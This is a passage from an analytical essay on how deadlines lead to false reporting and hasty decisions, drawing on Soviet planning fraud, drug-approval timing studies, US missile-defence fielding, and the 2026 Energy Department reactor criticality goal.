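The campaign therefore achieved a great deal, though much less than it claimed. A drop from 70 to 44 percent in four years is large, and the deadline may have helped by keeping officials focused on a subject that politicians had often neglected. But the deadline also did harm besides leading to the false claim. Gupta and colleagues found that officials had often used threats, including fines and the loss of government benefits, to make families build latrines.

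### Misreporting without a date

Critics can reply that people lie about results whenever they gain by it, so deadlines are not the real cause. Harrison supplies some evidence from a 2009 survey of more than 3,000 companies around the world. Accounting fraud affected 6.6 percent of companies whose senior executives had no performance pay, 10.5 percent where such pay made up to half of the total, and 15.5 percent where it made up more than half. Companies that pay large bonuses may differ in other ways, and they also have to report results at the end of a year or quarter, but this pattern appeared without any political deadline.

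The timing of the Soviet frauds supports the same conclusion. Managers faced month-end and year-end deadlines in every period that Harrison studied, but the party's fraud cases came in three waves, the largest in 1960, so something other than the deadlines must explain why fraud was so much worse in some years. Harrison attributes this to imitation. As managers saw others getting away with larger frauds, they tried them too, and their superiors grew more willing to believe impossible results. False reporting during the Great Leap Forward also had more to do with fear and absurd targets than with any particular date.

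The deadline still matters. A farm that falls behind on an open-ended goal can honestly say that it needs more time, whereas on 31 December it has either met the plan or missed it. It has to report one or the other, and the bonus or the threat of punishment makes reporting success much more attractive. The December rush of patents and the tank factory's extra fortnight are hard to explain without a deadline. But the amount of lying probably depends less on the deadline than on how far the target is from what people can achieve and what happens to those who admit missing it.

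### When a false report puts people in danger

Falsely reporting that a target was met can do less harm than meeting it. In the late 1950s Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States in meat consumption per person. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in the Riazan region, promised to triple its meat deliveries in 1959. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, and officials counted some deliveries several times. The scheme collapsed, many officials lost their posts and Larionov shot himself. Harrison points out that if Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more, the eventual shortage of meat would have been worse.

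False reports are dangerous when somebody relies on them to make a decision that affects other people's safety. The Chinese state relied on false harvest reports when it collected grain. An exaggerated patent count mostly wastes money, and an inflated figure for AI adoption may too, unless regulators take it as proof that the systems work safely in wide use. A false claim that every village has toilets can do harm more slowly if officials stop paying for new ones.

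A false report that a system has passed its tests is more dangerous than one that inflates quantities, because it clears the system for use, as the signed declaration for Chernobyl's unit 4 did. Filing such a report therefore also means fielding the system prematurely. This weakens the claim that plan deadlines produce false reports *instead of* early launches.

Plan deadlines also corrupted reporting on ordinary housing. Khrushchev had promised in 1957 to end the urban housing shortage within 10 to 12 years, and Chelyabinsk was building flats, schools and kindergartens quickly. In 1960 builders finished more than half of the year's work in December. In the last days of the year, the city's leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as complete, although they lacked floors, plaster, running water, drains or heating, and some had no roof. The city had done the same in the two previous years, and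 its administration had collected a million-ruble bonus for 1959. Repairing that year's new housing cost 11 million rubles. Four of the six new kindergartens closed or never opened.

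## Does the calendar by itself make decisions worse?

Chelyabinsk's leaders stood to receive a bonus when they accepted roofless flats in December. Drug regulators also approve far more drugs in December than in other months, although nobody pays them to. Drug approvals are a better test of how a date alone affects decisions than Chernobyl's unit 4, because there are thousands of them and researchers can also count the ones that turned out well.

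*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from regulators in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December had 15 percent of the American approvals and 21 percent of the others, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals were also about 50 percent more common in the last ten days or so of a month than in the earlier parts.

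This pattern probably arises because people like to finish their pending work before a new period begins, which Cohen and colleagues call desk-clearing. Formal rules do not explain it, because regulators' target times run from the day each application arrives, and Cohen and colleagues know of no country that judges regulators on their output for the calendar year. An unwritten quota is a less likely explanation, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports its approvals by budget year, which ends in September, so a quota should produce a rush then.

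No government chose the end of December as a deadline for these drugs, so it is not a symbolic deadline in the full sense. If decisions still get worse before it, even though no leader is waiting and there is no penalty for missing it, dates probably have some effect of their own.

### The safety of December drugs

Cohen and colleagues measured safety by counting the reports that doctors, patients and manufacturers file when they suspect a drug has caused harm. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. Haste could cause this even if every drug deserved approval, because regulators also decide the doses, the permitted uses and the warnings. A hurried reviewer might allow too high a dose or miss a dangerous interaction with another medicine.

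The American result is uncertain, with a 95 percent range from no effect to about 50 percent more reports. The European estimate is slightly smaller but more precise, with a range of roughly 6 to 32 percent.

Popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them, but the December effect remained when Cohen and colleagues allowed for the number of American prescriptions. They also checked whether regulators were saving their hardest cases for the end of the year, and found that drugs approved in December were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target. Companies might also time their weaker applications to reach regulators when they are busy. To test this, they worked out when each American application since 1998 should have been ready for a decision. Drugs due in December had no more reports than others, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase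 of 20 percent.

In years when regulators left an unusually large share of approvals until December, the drugs approved that month also had more reports each, which fits well with haste as the cause. In the United States, a 9-percentage-point increase in December's share went with about 10 percent more reports per drug, and Europe had a similar pattern.

### Thanksgiving and Lunar New Year

National holidays provide a better test, because they affect some regulators and not others. The FDA approved more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving than in any other week outside December, while regulators elsewhere approved slightly fewer than usual. Before Lunar New Year, approvals surged in Asia but not in the United States or Europe. The Asian surge is only weakly significant, perhaps partly because Cohen and colleagues counted Japan among the countries that celebrate Lunar New Year, although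 Japan moved its new year to 1 January in 1873.

A drug's readiness does not depend on the holidays of the country reviewing it, so this is good evidence that holidays affect when regulators decide. The safety results at first seem to fit the same pattern. Drugs approved in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving had more than twice the usual number of reports of safety problems, while those approved in Europe that week had fewer than usual. Drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year had no more reports than usual in the United States and Europe combined.

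But the Thanksgiving effect is too large to take at face value. The FDA approved only two or three drugs that week in an average year, so a few drugs with very many reports could account for much of the effect.

The Lunar New Year comparison has a worse problem. When Cohen and colleagues looked only at serious harm in the United States, drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year had about two-thirds more reported deaths, a statistically significant difference. FDA staff had no obvious reason to hurry before that holiday, so the method can apparently produce an effect where there should be none. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless write that their results hold for serious effects.

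If haste is to blame, drugs that Chinese and South Korean regulators approved just before Lunar New Year should have worse safety records in those countries. Cohen and colleagues could not test this because they had no reports of adverse effects from Asia. They could show only that the holiday changed the timing of approvals.

### The estimate of deaths

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. For the lower figure, they start with the average of 77 drugs that regulators approve each December. A drug approved in another month has about 1,200 reports, so if each December drug has 20 percent more, that would be about 18,500 extra reports. In the United States, 7.6 percent of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths. The higher figure comes from less cautious assumptions.

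The lower figure is conservative in some ways. It assumes that regulators would have approved every December drug anyway, with better labels and doses, and it leaves out all harm short of death. Many adverse effects also go unreported. But the figure counts each extra report of a death as a death that the drug caused, although a report records only a suspicion and many of the patients were already seriously ill. It also applies the American share of deaths to Europe. The American 20 percent could be close to zero, in which case the American part of the total would be too. The estimate gives a rough idea of how many deaths the effect could cause if it is real, but it should not be quoted as a death toll.

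### Deadlines with a penalty

Researchers have argued for longer about the FDA's formal deadlines, which date from 1992. Under a law of that year, drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers, and in return the agency must complete nine out of ten reviews on time. It has six months for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or improve on existing treatments. For other drugs it had twelve months at first and ten after 1997. Missing the targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

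In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues challenged the finding in the same journal that year, using the agency's records.

The FDA published the data behind the challenge, which cover 314 new drugs. It had approved 88 of them in roughly the last two months before a deadline. Five of those 88 (5.7 percent) later left the market for safety reasons, compared with six of the other 226 (2.7 percent). Of the deadline drugs, 11.4 percent later received new boxed warnings, the most serious kind a drug label can carry, compared with 8.4 percent of the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant.

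However, these data do not rule out harm from the deadlines. With only 11 withdrawals, they are compatible with odds of withdrawal anywhere from one-third lower to seven times higher for deadline drugs. The comparison group may also make any harm look smaller, because four of its six withdrawals were drugs that had needed two or three rounds of review, which means the agency had already found problems with them.

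The FDA approved all five of the deadline drugs that later left the market, including the painkiller Vioxx, within three days of the end of the deadline period. Reviewers may have finished most deadline drugs that late, but this can't be checked because the FDA gave dates only for the drugs that later had problems.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first showed that the deadlines had changed the timing of the agency's decisions. After 1992, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the rate then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. Before the law, there was no similar jump in the sixth month.

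They then followed 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.92 times as high. They suspect the damage occurs late in a review, when officials consult outside advisers and settle the warnings. A deadline leaves less time for that work, as it does for testing at the end of an engineering project.

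Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, two of whom had signed the 2008 challenge, replied to this as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argued that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out other obvious causes. When they corrected the data and added those causes, they found no robust or significant link between deadlines and safety problems.

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), a team of five that included all three of these critics, then did their own study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. It followed 219 drugs until 2016, all submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had new boxed warnings. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, reported for a regulatory news service that how close a drug's approval came to its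 target date did not predict either outcome. Priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely to receive a new boxed warning, but they treat serious illnesses, for which doctors accept more risk.

Schick, Miller and colleagues concluded that reviewers could not have foreseen these problems from the information they had. If so, another month of review would not have helped. But the study covered only facts that are easy to quantify, such as the size of a trial. A reviewer with more time might notice something in the trial results that such a study would miss.

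The critics worked for the agency whose decisions they were defending, but they also knew its records best. Other researchers counted a wider range of safety events and included biological medicines. They found that these events were 1.9 times as common among drugs approved near a deadline. In the same analysis, drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer events, so a quick review was not necessarily careless. The effect of formal deadlines on drug safety remains unsettled. Serious problems are so rare that moving two or three drugs between groups could change a result, and the two sides disagree about which drugs belong in each group.

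### Spending before the money expires

American government departments must commit most of their annual budget by 30 September or lose it. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) examined 14.6 million federal purchases, worth $2.6 trillion, made from 2004 to 2009. Spending in the last week of the budget year was 4.9 times the average for other weeks.

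The study also used quality ratings for 686 large information technology projects. The ratings combined the judgement of each agency's chief information officer with data on cost and delays. The odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year as for other projects, depending on the method. These ratings do not measure safety, but delays and cost overruns are at least a sign of poor planning.

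Liebman and Mahoney argue that the year-end spending rush happens because departments hold money back in case something urgent comes up. If nothing does, they spend what is left on things they value less. Contracting staff also have less time for each purchase during the rush. A large programme that has already chosen what to build would face only the shortage of contracting time.

The Department of Justice's budget year ends on 30 September, like other departments', but it has special permission to carry unused technology money into the next year. Its technology spending did not jump in the last week of the year, and its projects did not get worse. The harm in other departments therefore seems to come from the prospect of losing unspent money rather than from the date itself. Liebman and Mahoney warn that this result comes from one department and a small number of contracts. If it holds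 more widely, governments could reduce the damage without abolishing the deadline. In their model, letting departments keep unspent money for three extra months achieves almost three-quarters of the benefit of letting them keep it for good.

This does not fit easily with the drug results, since regulators hurried in December even though they faced no penalty for waiting. The two findings may be compatible if habit alone causes a modest rush and a penalty makes it much larger.

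### When hurrying is worth it

Even if rushed approvals cause more harm, they may prevent more deaths than they cause. Cohen and colleagues concede this, because they could count the people hurt by drugs approved in December but not the people helped. If regulators are generally too cautious, a laxer review could bring them closer to the right standard. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that formal deadlines may do more good than harm if they speed up decisions enough.

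Suppose a new drug would prevent 300 deaths a year, or 25 a month, but a hurried review leaves a mistake on the label that causes 20 extra deaths a year. If the regulator takes four years to correct it, the mistake causes 80 deaths, so hurrying is worthwhile only if it brings approval forward by more than about three months. A formal deadline on a slow agency might achieve that. A December rush probably saves only a few weeks, because the reviewer would otherwise finish in the new year. For a hay fever drug that prevents no deaths, almost any fatal mistake on the label would outweigh the time saved.

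Cohen and colleagues also point out that a regulator that is too cautious should relax its standards for every drug, not only for those that happen to come up for a decision in December.

They propose two remedies. The first is to spread approvals out, for example by capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months. Their figures suggest the cap would have little effect in the United States, where an average December has slightly less than twice as many approvals as other months. Elsewhere it would delay almost a third of December's approvals. The cap could also hold up good drugs whose reviews were complete.

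Their other remedy is a "holding tank". A drug approved at the end of a month or year, or just before a long holiday, would have a final check afterwards, perhaps in early January, before it went on sale. This seems the better idea, because it deals with the quality of the decision and delays the drug by only a few weeks. It would work only if reviewers were willing to reverse a decision they had just made, so a different team should probably do the check. The same arrangement could suit any programme in which a government can announce a result on the chosen day and start using the technology later.

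### From routine decisions to single programmes

Dates clearly affect when officials act. The evidence that they also lead officials to make worse decisions is fairly good for contracts, suggestive for drugs approved in December, and disputed for formal deadlines in drug reviews. None of this evidence comes from rockets or reactors, where there are reasons to expect either a larger or a smaller effect.

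The pressure on a prestige project should be greater than on a drug reviewer in December, who has no head of state waiting for the result. The project may also be months or years from ready when its date arrives, whereas a drug awaiting a December decision has usually been through most of its review. But a single launch gets far more attention than one drug file among dozens, and hundreds of engineers have a chance to object, although, as with Soyuz 1, engineers may not speak up or may be ignored if they do.

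The drug results help explain why it is hard to tell from the history of large programmes whether symbolic deadlines raise the risk of accidents. If such a deadline raised the chance of an accident by a fifth, from 5 to 6 percent, researchers would need about 8,000 projects with a deadline and 8,000 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Detecting even a doubling, to 10 percent, would take more than 400 of each. Historians have a few dozen cases at most, so they could easily miss an effect as large as the one Cohen and colleagues report.

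Researchers would need far fewer projects if they counted skipped tests instead of accidents. If 30 percent of ordinary projects and 45 percent of those with a symbolic deadline went into use without a required test, about 160 projects of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could draw them from satellites, power stations, weapons and government computer systems in several countries. They would need to record each project's required tests and promised date at the outset, before anyone knew the outcome.

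Early elections could make the comparison fairer. When a government unexpectedly calls one, projects already under way face a political deadline unrelated to their technical condition. Researchers could compare projects that were a few months from completion when the election was called with similar projects at times when no election was near. If the first group dropped more tests, the election date would be the most likely reason.

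## What gives way when the date cannot move

American auditors and journalists have documented what managers gave up in two programmes with deadlines set by presidents. In December 2002 George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding a defence against long-range missiles by 2004. In May 2025 Donald Trump asked for three new test reactors to reach criticality by 4 July 2026. By those deadlines, the Pentagon had installed weapons it had not finished testing, and the reactor companies had run a very limited kind of test under new and much shorter safety rules.

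### The order to field interceptors

The system Bush wanted is called Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Satellites and radars track an enemy warhead as it coasts through space. A three-stage booster then carries up a "kill vehicle", which steers into the warhead and destroys it by the force of the collision. In the last moments of the flight, the kill vehicle has to distinguish the warhead from any decoys around it.

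In August 2000 the Pentagon's director of testing reviewed the missile defence system, which had missed its target in two of its first three attempts. He concluded that the results justified more development but not deployment, and made 50 recommendations for better tests. President Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Missile Defense* (2004) that the plan in 2000 had been to make 16 intercept attempts by the end of 2004 and three more during the 2005 budget year, when the system would enter service.

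Bush's order brought the first interceptors forward by about a year. The Pentagon planned to have ten in place before 1 October 2004 and another ten in 2005. By June 2003 it had tried to hit a target eight times and succeeded five times. But Boese reported in *GAO Warns Against Hurrying Missile Defense Deployment* that all eight tests used a weaker substitute for the real booster and repeated much the same scenario, at lower speeds and shorter ranges than in a real attack.

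The official reason for the hurry was the threat from North Korea and the Middle East. The case for a Middle Eastern threat was weak. *Technical Realities* (2004), a critical study of the system by the Union of Concerned Scientists, pointed out that no country in the region could deploy a long-range missile by 2005, and that the available radars faced the wrong way. North Korea was a more serious concern, although it too had yet to deploy such missiles and only might do so in the future. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, promised only "a very preliminary, modest capability", which could reasonably seem better than no defence.

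The deadline also fell about five weeks before the presidential election of November 2004. Carl Levin and Jack Reed, two Democratic senators who were sceptical of missile defence, concluded that the two were connected. Reed said that the decision to deploy an untested system seemed "motivated more by politics than effective military strategy". The timing is suggestive, but 30 September is also the last day of the American budget year, so the Pentagon could have chosen it for administrative reasons. The hurry also dated back at least to the Clinton administration, when a 1998 panel led by the retired general Larry Welch described the Pentagon's missile defence programmes as a "rush to failure".

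A month's delay would have done harm only if North Korea had attacked during that month and the interceptors had worked. Since nobody knew whether they would work, having them in September rather than the following spring had little proven military value. The wish for a defence was probably sincere, but the choice of date looks at least partly symbolic.

### Building first and testing later

The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme for the Pentagon, had originally planned eight steps. Its engineers would check that the main technologies were mature, finish the design and test the system end to end with production parts before the agency decided whether to build it. To meet the date, the agency carried out most of the steps at once.

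In February 2004 GAO reported that the agency had not flight-tested any component in the form it would deploy. The agency did not plan to try out Cobra Dane, an important radar in Alaska, in a flight test before September, or to test the complete system by then. It had also postponed thorough ground tests of the kill vehicle for lack of money. By the strict definition this was premature fielding, because both the Pentagon's director of testing and the agency's own plan had called for more tests before deployment.

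The Pentagon maintained that the schedule was "event driven", meaning that the system would enter service when tests showed it was ready, but GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) concluded that time pressure had caused the agency to stray from its own strategy. By the end of 2005 the agency still had not completed a successful end-to-end test with production hardware, so it could not estimate how well the system would perform, yet it had left its performance goals unchanged.

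Once the first date had passed, the agency began to give up equipment to get some of its testing back. It had ten interceptors in place in December 2005 instead of the 20 it had promised. It had lowered the target to 18 after an explosion at a supplier's plant cut the supply of boosters, and then to 14 after two failed flight tests, when managers set more interceptors aside for ground testing. They also took money meant for two radars to pay for a revised test programme.

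Costs rose from a planned $6.7 billion to about $7.7 billion. Most of the extra billion went on maintaining equipment already in the field, which the agency had not fully estimated at the start, so the increase is a poor measure of what the hurry cost. It also leaves out work the agency postponed to the next two-year phase. The main contractor's overspending is a better measure. It reached $365 million, or 25 percent, in the 2005 budget year. About $102 million of that came from the kill vehicle, where poor quality control and technical problems had raised the cost. The agency's own audits found unclear design requirements and badly controlled design changes, and GAO traced the quality problems to the accelerated schedule.

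GAO also found a useful comparison in two of the agency's other programmes, an aircraft-mounted laser and another type of interceptor. Neither had to enter service yet, and the agency kept to the normal order of testing for both. The same organisation, with the same leaders, therefore behaved differently when it had no fielding date to meet. This is better evidence that the date mattered than any senator's statement, although the laser programme also ran over budget.

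The agency had unusual freedom to make these trade-offs. The Pentagon had in effect suspended its normal purchasing rules for missile defence, so the agency's director could change the goals without the approval that most large programmes need. The director could also decide whether a cost increase was large enough to report to Congress.

### The next interceptor

In 2004, before showing that the first kill vehicle worked, the agency committed to an improved version, which it again built while still developing it. It delivered 12 interceptors of the new type, which failed both of its flight tests, and stopped deliveries in 2011. According to an extract from GAO's 2012 report published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the cost of the flight tests needed to prove the new version rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. An official expected repairs to ten of the interceptors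 to cost another $180 million. The agency had wanted the new version ready in 2009, but it would not know before 2013 whether it could declare it operational.

Bush's deadline does not directly explain these failures, because the new version was not due until years later. But building before testing seems to have become the programme's normal practice, and a practice that began in the rush to meet a deadline can continue after the deadline has passed.

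The improved interceptor first hit a target in June 2014, and it or later versions hit targets again in 2017, 2019 and 2023. Counting every version since 1999, the system had succeeded in 12 of about 20 attempts by the end of 2023. The recent successes are encouraging, but they came more than a decade after the first interceptors went into their silos.

An unreliable interceptor is mostly a waste of money in peacetime. In a war it could still be useful, since without it the enemy missile would certainly get through. The danger is that leaders may trust it too much. Suppose each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting, and the army fires four at one missile. If the interceptors fail independently, the chance that all four miss is about 6 percent. But if the 50 percent reflects doubt about a design fault they would all share, the chance that all four miss is 50 percent. A president who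 believed the chance was 6 percent when it was really 50 percent might take a risk in a crisis that they would otherwise avoid.

Firing more interceptors does not help if they all share a fault, but a realistic test can reveal the fault before the weapon is needed. The tests the agency postponed were therefore the most important ones for safety. No enemy has fired a long-range missile at the United States, so the harm so far has been financial.

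### Three reactors by Independence Day

Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), contained two timetables. Reactors at the department's own facilities should be able to start operating safely within two years of a complete application. For a separate pilot programme "outside the National Laboratories", the energy secretary was to approve at least three reactors, with the goal that each should reach criticality by 4 July 2026, little more than 13 months after Trump signed the order.

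The order gives no technical reason for the shorter timetable. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, a defence of the programme, concedes that the choice of the 250th anniversary was "certainly for effect" and did not match any specific need. Kathryn Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, said building a research reactor usually takes at least two years.

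The department chose 11 projects from ten companies for the pilot programme. In April 2026 it selected four companies for a follow-up scheme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. Four reactors from the two schemes reached criticality by the deadline.

| Company and reactor | Date in 2026 | Place | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Nuclear, Mark-0 | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot programme |
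| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | 18 June | Utah | Pilot programme |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Launch Pad |
| Aalo Atomics, Critical Test Reactor | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot programme |

Aalo's reactor started at 20 minutes past midnight on the anniversary itself.

### What a zero-power test shows

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. A reactor is critical when each split leads on average to exactly one more, so the reaction neither dies out nor grows. A reactor can be critical at almost any power level. All four companies demonstrated zero-power criticality. World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* describes this as a chain reaction that does not reach operating temperature or need a fluid to carry heat away.

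Such a test lets engineers check their calculations of how neutrons behave in the core, measure how strongly each control rod affects the reaction, and confirm that the rods can shut it down. Builders of early reactors ran similar tests on almost every new design. New Atlas compares the test to getting a car engine to turn over for the first time.

Most of the difficulties of running a power reactor arise only once it gets hot. A zero-power test cannot show whether the coolant removes enough heat, how the fuel holds up after months of use, or whether the reactor stays stable when its output changes quickly. It also provides little evidence about cooling after shutdown. Fission products keep giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, which is why Chernobyl's unit 4 needed power for its pumps, but a zero-power reactor produces too few fission products for that heat to matter.

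The low power also makes the test fairly safe. Aalo's planned power reactor, Aalo-X, should produce 30 megawatts of heat. A test reactor running at one kilowatt would build up radioactive material 30,000 times more slowly. In *Aalo's 2026 Plan* (Arafat, 2026), the company's president describes the risk to people outside the site as essentially zero. Staff standing nearby face more danger if the reaction surges. An operator died after such an accident at a zero-power reactor in Buenos Aires in 1983.

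The Department of Energy (2026) greatly overstated the result of Antares's test when it announced that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". The test confirmed only that the reactor could operate safely without producing heat, and any practical use would require heat.

### A narrowed milestone?

Trump's order set criticality as the target without specifying a power level, and physicists have always used the word for zero-power reactions too. On that point, the department met the target as written, without narrowing it. Breakthrough Journal correctly adds that nobody had promised commercial power stations by the anniversary.

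The order did, however, say that the purpose of testing was "to establish fundamental technological viability". A zero-power test only partly establishes this, because a reactor whose core behaves as predicted may still have a cooling system that does not work. The wording let companies choose the easiest version of the goal, and the deadline gave them a strong reason to do so.

Aalo is the clearest example. In 2025 its co-founder Yasir Arafat said that Aalo-X would be the first new sodium-cooled reactor to start in the United States in over four decades, and he expected it to go critical in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Aalo breaks ground for experimental reactor*. By February 2026 the company was building a separate zero-power reactor for 4 July. Arafat explained in an article that this reactor could be "built and licensed extremely fast" because it needed no cooling. He still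 promised at the start of the article that Aalo-X would go critical by Independence Day, but later gave early 2027 as the date.

After the test, the Department of Energy announced that Aalo-X had reached criticality. The American Nuclear Society's *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* more exactly described the machine as a full-scale, zero-power version of the planned Aalo-X. The core was full size, but the test did not include the sodium cooling that was supposed to make the reactor notable. This was a narrower milestone for Aalo, though the company had openly explained the change months before.

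Radiant, another company in the pilot programme, had entered a full-power design, but shortly before the deadline it hoped only to install its reactor in a test building and begin testing by 4 July. The date favoured companies that attempted less, which matters when judging the programme by its four successes.

The Department of Energy also relaxed the rules on which reactors counted. On 1 July, after Deployable Energy's test, it declared that it had fulfilled Trump's directive, but Deployable was not in the pilot programme for which the order had set the goal. According to *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (Nuclear News, 2026), the department had met the spirit of the order but perhaps not yet its letter. Three days later, Aalo's reactor became the third in the pilot programme to achieve criticality.

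The goal's phrase "outside the National Laboratories" is also ambiguous. It could mean that private companies, not the laboratories, would build and run the reactors. If it refers to location, only one reactor met the goal by the deadline, because Idaho National Laboratory counts three of the four as located there and only Valar's was in Utah. None of this affects safety much, but it shows that a target's meaning can change in many small ways while officials still report it as exceeded.

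### Rewriting the rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally licenses commercial reactors in the United States, through a public and often slow process. The Energy Department has kept the power to authorise its own reactors, which have mostly served research and weapons work. Trump's order extended that power to the private pilot reactors, on the argument that a reactor that sells no electricity is a research reactor.

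A company in the programme first agrees with the department on its approach to safety, then submits a preliminary and a final safety analysis. A separate team checks whether the finished plant and its staff are ready to start. About 30 of the department's experts and a dozen on loan from the commission were reviewing the designs in early 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *EM Specialists Help DOE Achieve Criticality Milestones for Advanced Reactors* (2026), the readiness teams interviewed staff on site, watched demonstrations and checked that the companies had corrected the problems found. The department therefore kept its safety reviews, although it was also responsible for meeting the date.

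Each applicant also had help from a "concierge team", whose members reported directly to the energy secretary. The order had required such teams. A department lawyer told companies in June 2025 that its job was to make sure the government was "no longer a barrier".

The department then changed the standards the reviewers applied. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that officials had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total, from the internal directives that govern such reactors. They had shared the new versions with the companies but not the public. The department could do this legally because its directives, unlike federal regulations, do not require public comment.

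Page counts are a rough measure, since a shorter rule can be just as strict, but some of the changes were clearly substantive. The new rules no longer require operators to keep radiation as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can, or companies to assign an engineer to each critical safety system. Discharges of radioactive material into public sewers were "prohibited", with some exceptions, and now "should be avoided". Seven security directives totalling more than 500 pages were replaced by one of 23 pages, which omits the detailed requirements for firearms training and emergency drills.

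Experts disagreed about some of these changes. Huff thought the requirement to keep reducing radiation was worth reconsidering, because operators had often applied it too strictly. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, did not think the requirement had been a great problem. Huff criticised the looser environmental rules and said she would have wanted a public discussion of them. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought companies could now largely write their own security requirements, which worried him because some of the new designs use more highly enriched uranium that thieves might want.

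The department replied that it was keeping its safety and security standards while speeding up reviews. It described the versions it had given companies as part of an "iterative effort", but the copies Brumfiel obtained had "Approved" on the cover. The department had published the rules by the end of February, a little over four months before the deadline, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

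The shorter rules probably did little to help the companies meet the date. Christopher Hanson, a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whom Trump had dismissed, pointed out that detailed rules tell a contractor how to comply, so removing them can make compliance less clear. Tison Campbell, a former lawyer at the commission, said that companies relying on the new directives might break other laws that still apply, such as the Clean Water Act.

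The administration evidently wanted looser rules regardless of the anniversary. The same order told the department to revise its procedures for all advanced reactors, not just the pilot ones, within 90 days. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, gave lower costs as one of his reasons for ending the radiation requirement. The deadline better explains why officials rewrote so much in a few months and gave the companies the new rules before the public had seen them.

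### Prototypes and distractions

Defenders of the programme think that American companies have made nuclear power expensive by going straight from paper designs to full-size commercial plants, and so discovering mistakes when they cost the most to fix. Breakthrough Journal blames this for some of the major problems in building the last two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. A small prototype lets a company find out cheaply that a part does not fit or a procedure does not work. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for the clean-energy group ClearPath, credit the criticality goal with helping to get the four reactors built.

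This is a good argument for prototypes and a reasonable one for having some deadline, but a weaker one for this deadline. A company free to start in the autumn would have learned just as much and might have been able to include the cooling system.

Some supporters of nuclear power object to the pilot programme for a different reason. The American Nuclear Society's *Fostering a nuclear landscape to power America's next 250 years* (2026) treats it as a sign of a lack of focus that could derail the industry's revival. The paper cites an analysis of 22 new nuclear projects, of which 11 aimed to supply customers commercially. Seven of those already had buyers, and five were well ahead with licensing and finance. On this view, the government should have concentrated on helping such projects instead of on an anniversary. The department offered the pilot companies no money, though, so the main public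 resource they used was the time of its experts, including those borrowed from the regulator that licenses commercial plants.

The programme continued after the deadline. Oklo, another of the original companies, later brought a low-power test reactor to criticality on private land in Texas, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones*. Deep Fission, which wants to put reactors in boreholes a mile underground, won approval for its safety design agreement, the first step in the process. By August Valar had raised $1 billion, according to Move the Needle's *The nuclear startup betting on reactors by the thousand* (2026). Investors, as much as the White House, may therefore have rewarded young companies for being ready by the date.

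### When the reactors get hot

In the reactor programme, scope and rules gave way, while in missile defence it was mainly testing, along with the number of interceptors and the budget. As far as the public record shows, the reactor companies did not skip any test required before zero power. They chose a stage of testing they could reach in time. This limited the possible harm, because a badly run test at that stage could have killed someone in the building but could not have contaminated a region.

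Looser rules on guarding fuel or discharging radioactive waste make little difference to a reactor that runs for a few hours at almost no power, but they matter much more for one that runs for a year. Even then the scale is modest, since Aalo-X would produce about a hundredth as much heat as Chernobyl's unit 4 and build up radioactive material at roughly a hundredth of the rate. But the companies hope to sell such reactors in large numbers, and Antares plans to have its reactors at military bases in 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers race for Trump goal of 'criticality' before July 4 deadline*.

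The new standards could also spread. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is considering changes to its own rules, including the requirement to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable, according to the American Institute of Physics. If it follows the Energy Department, ordinary power stations would no longer have to meet a standard that officials first dropped while working towards a holiday. The change could still be right, and a public process might support it.

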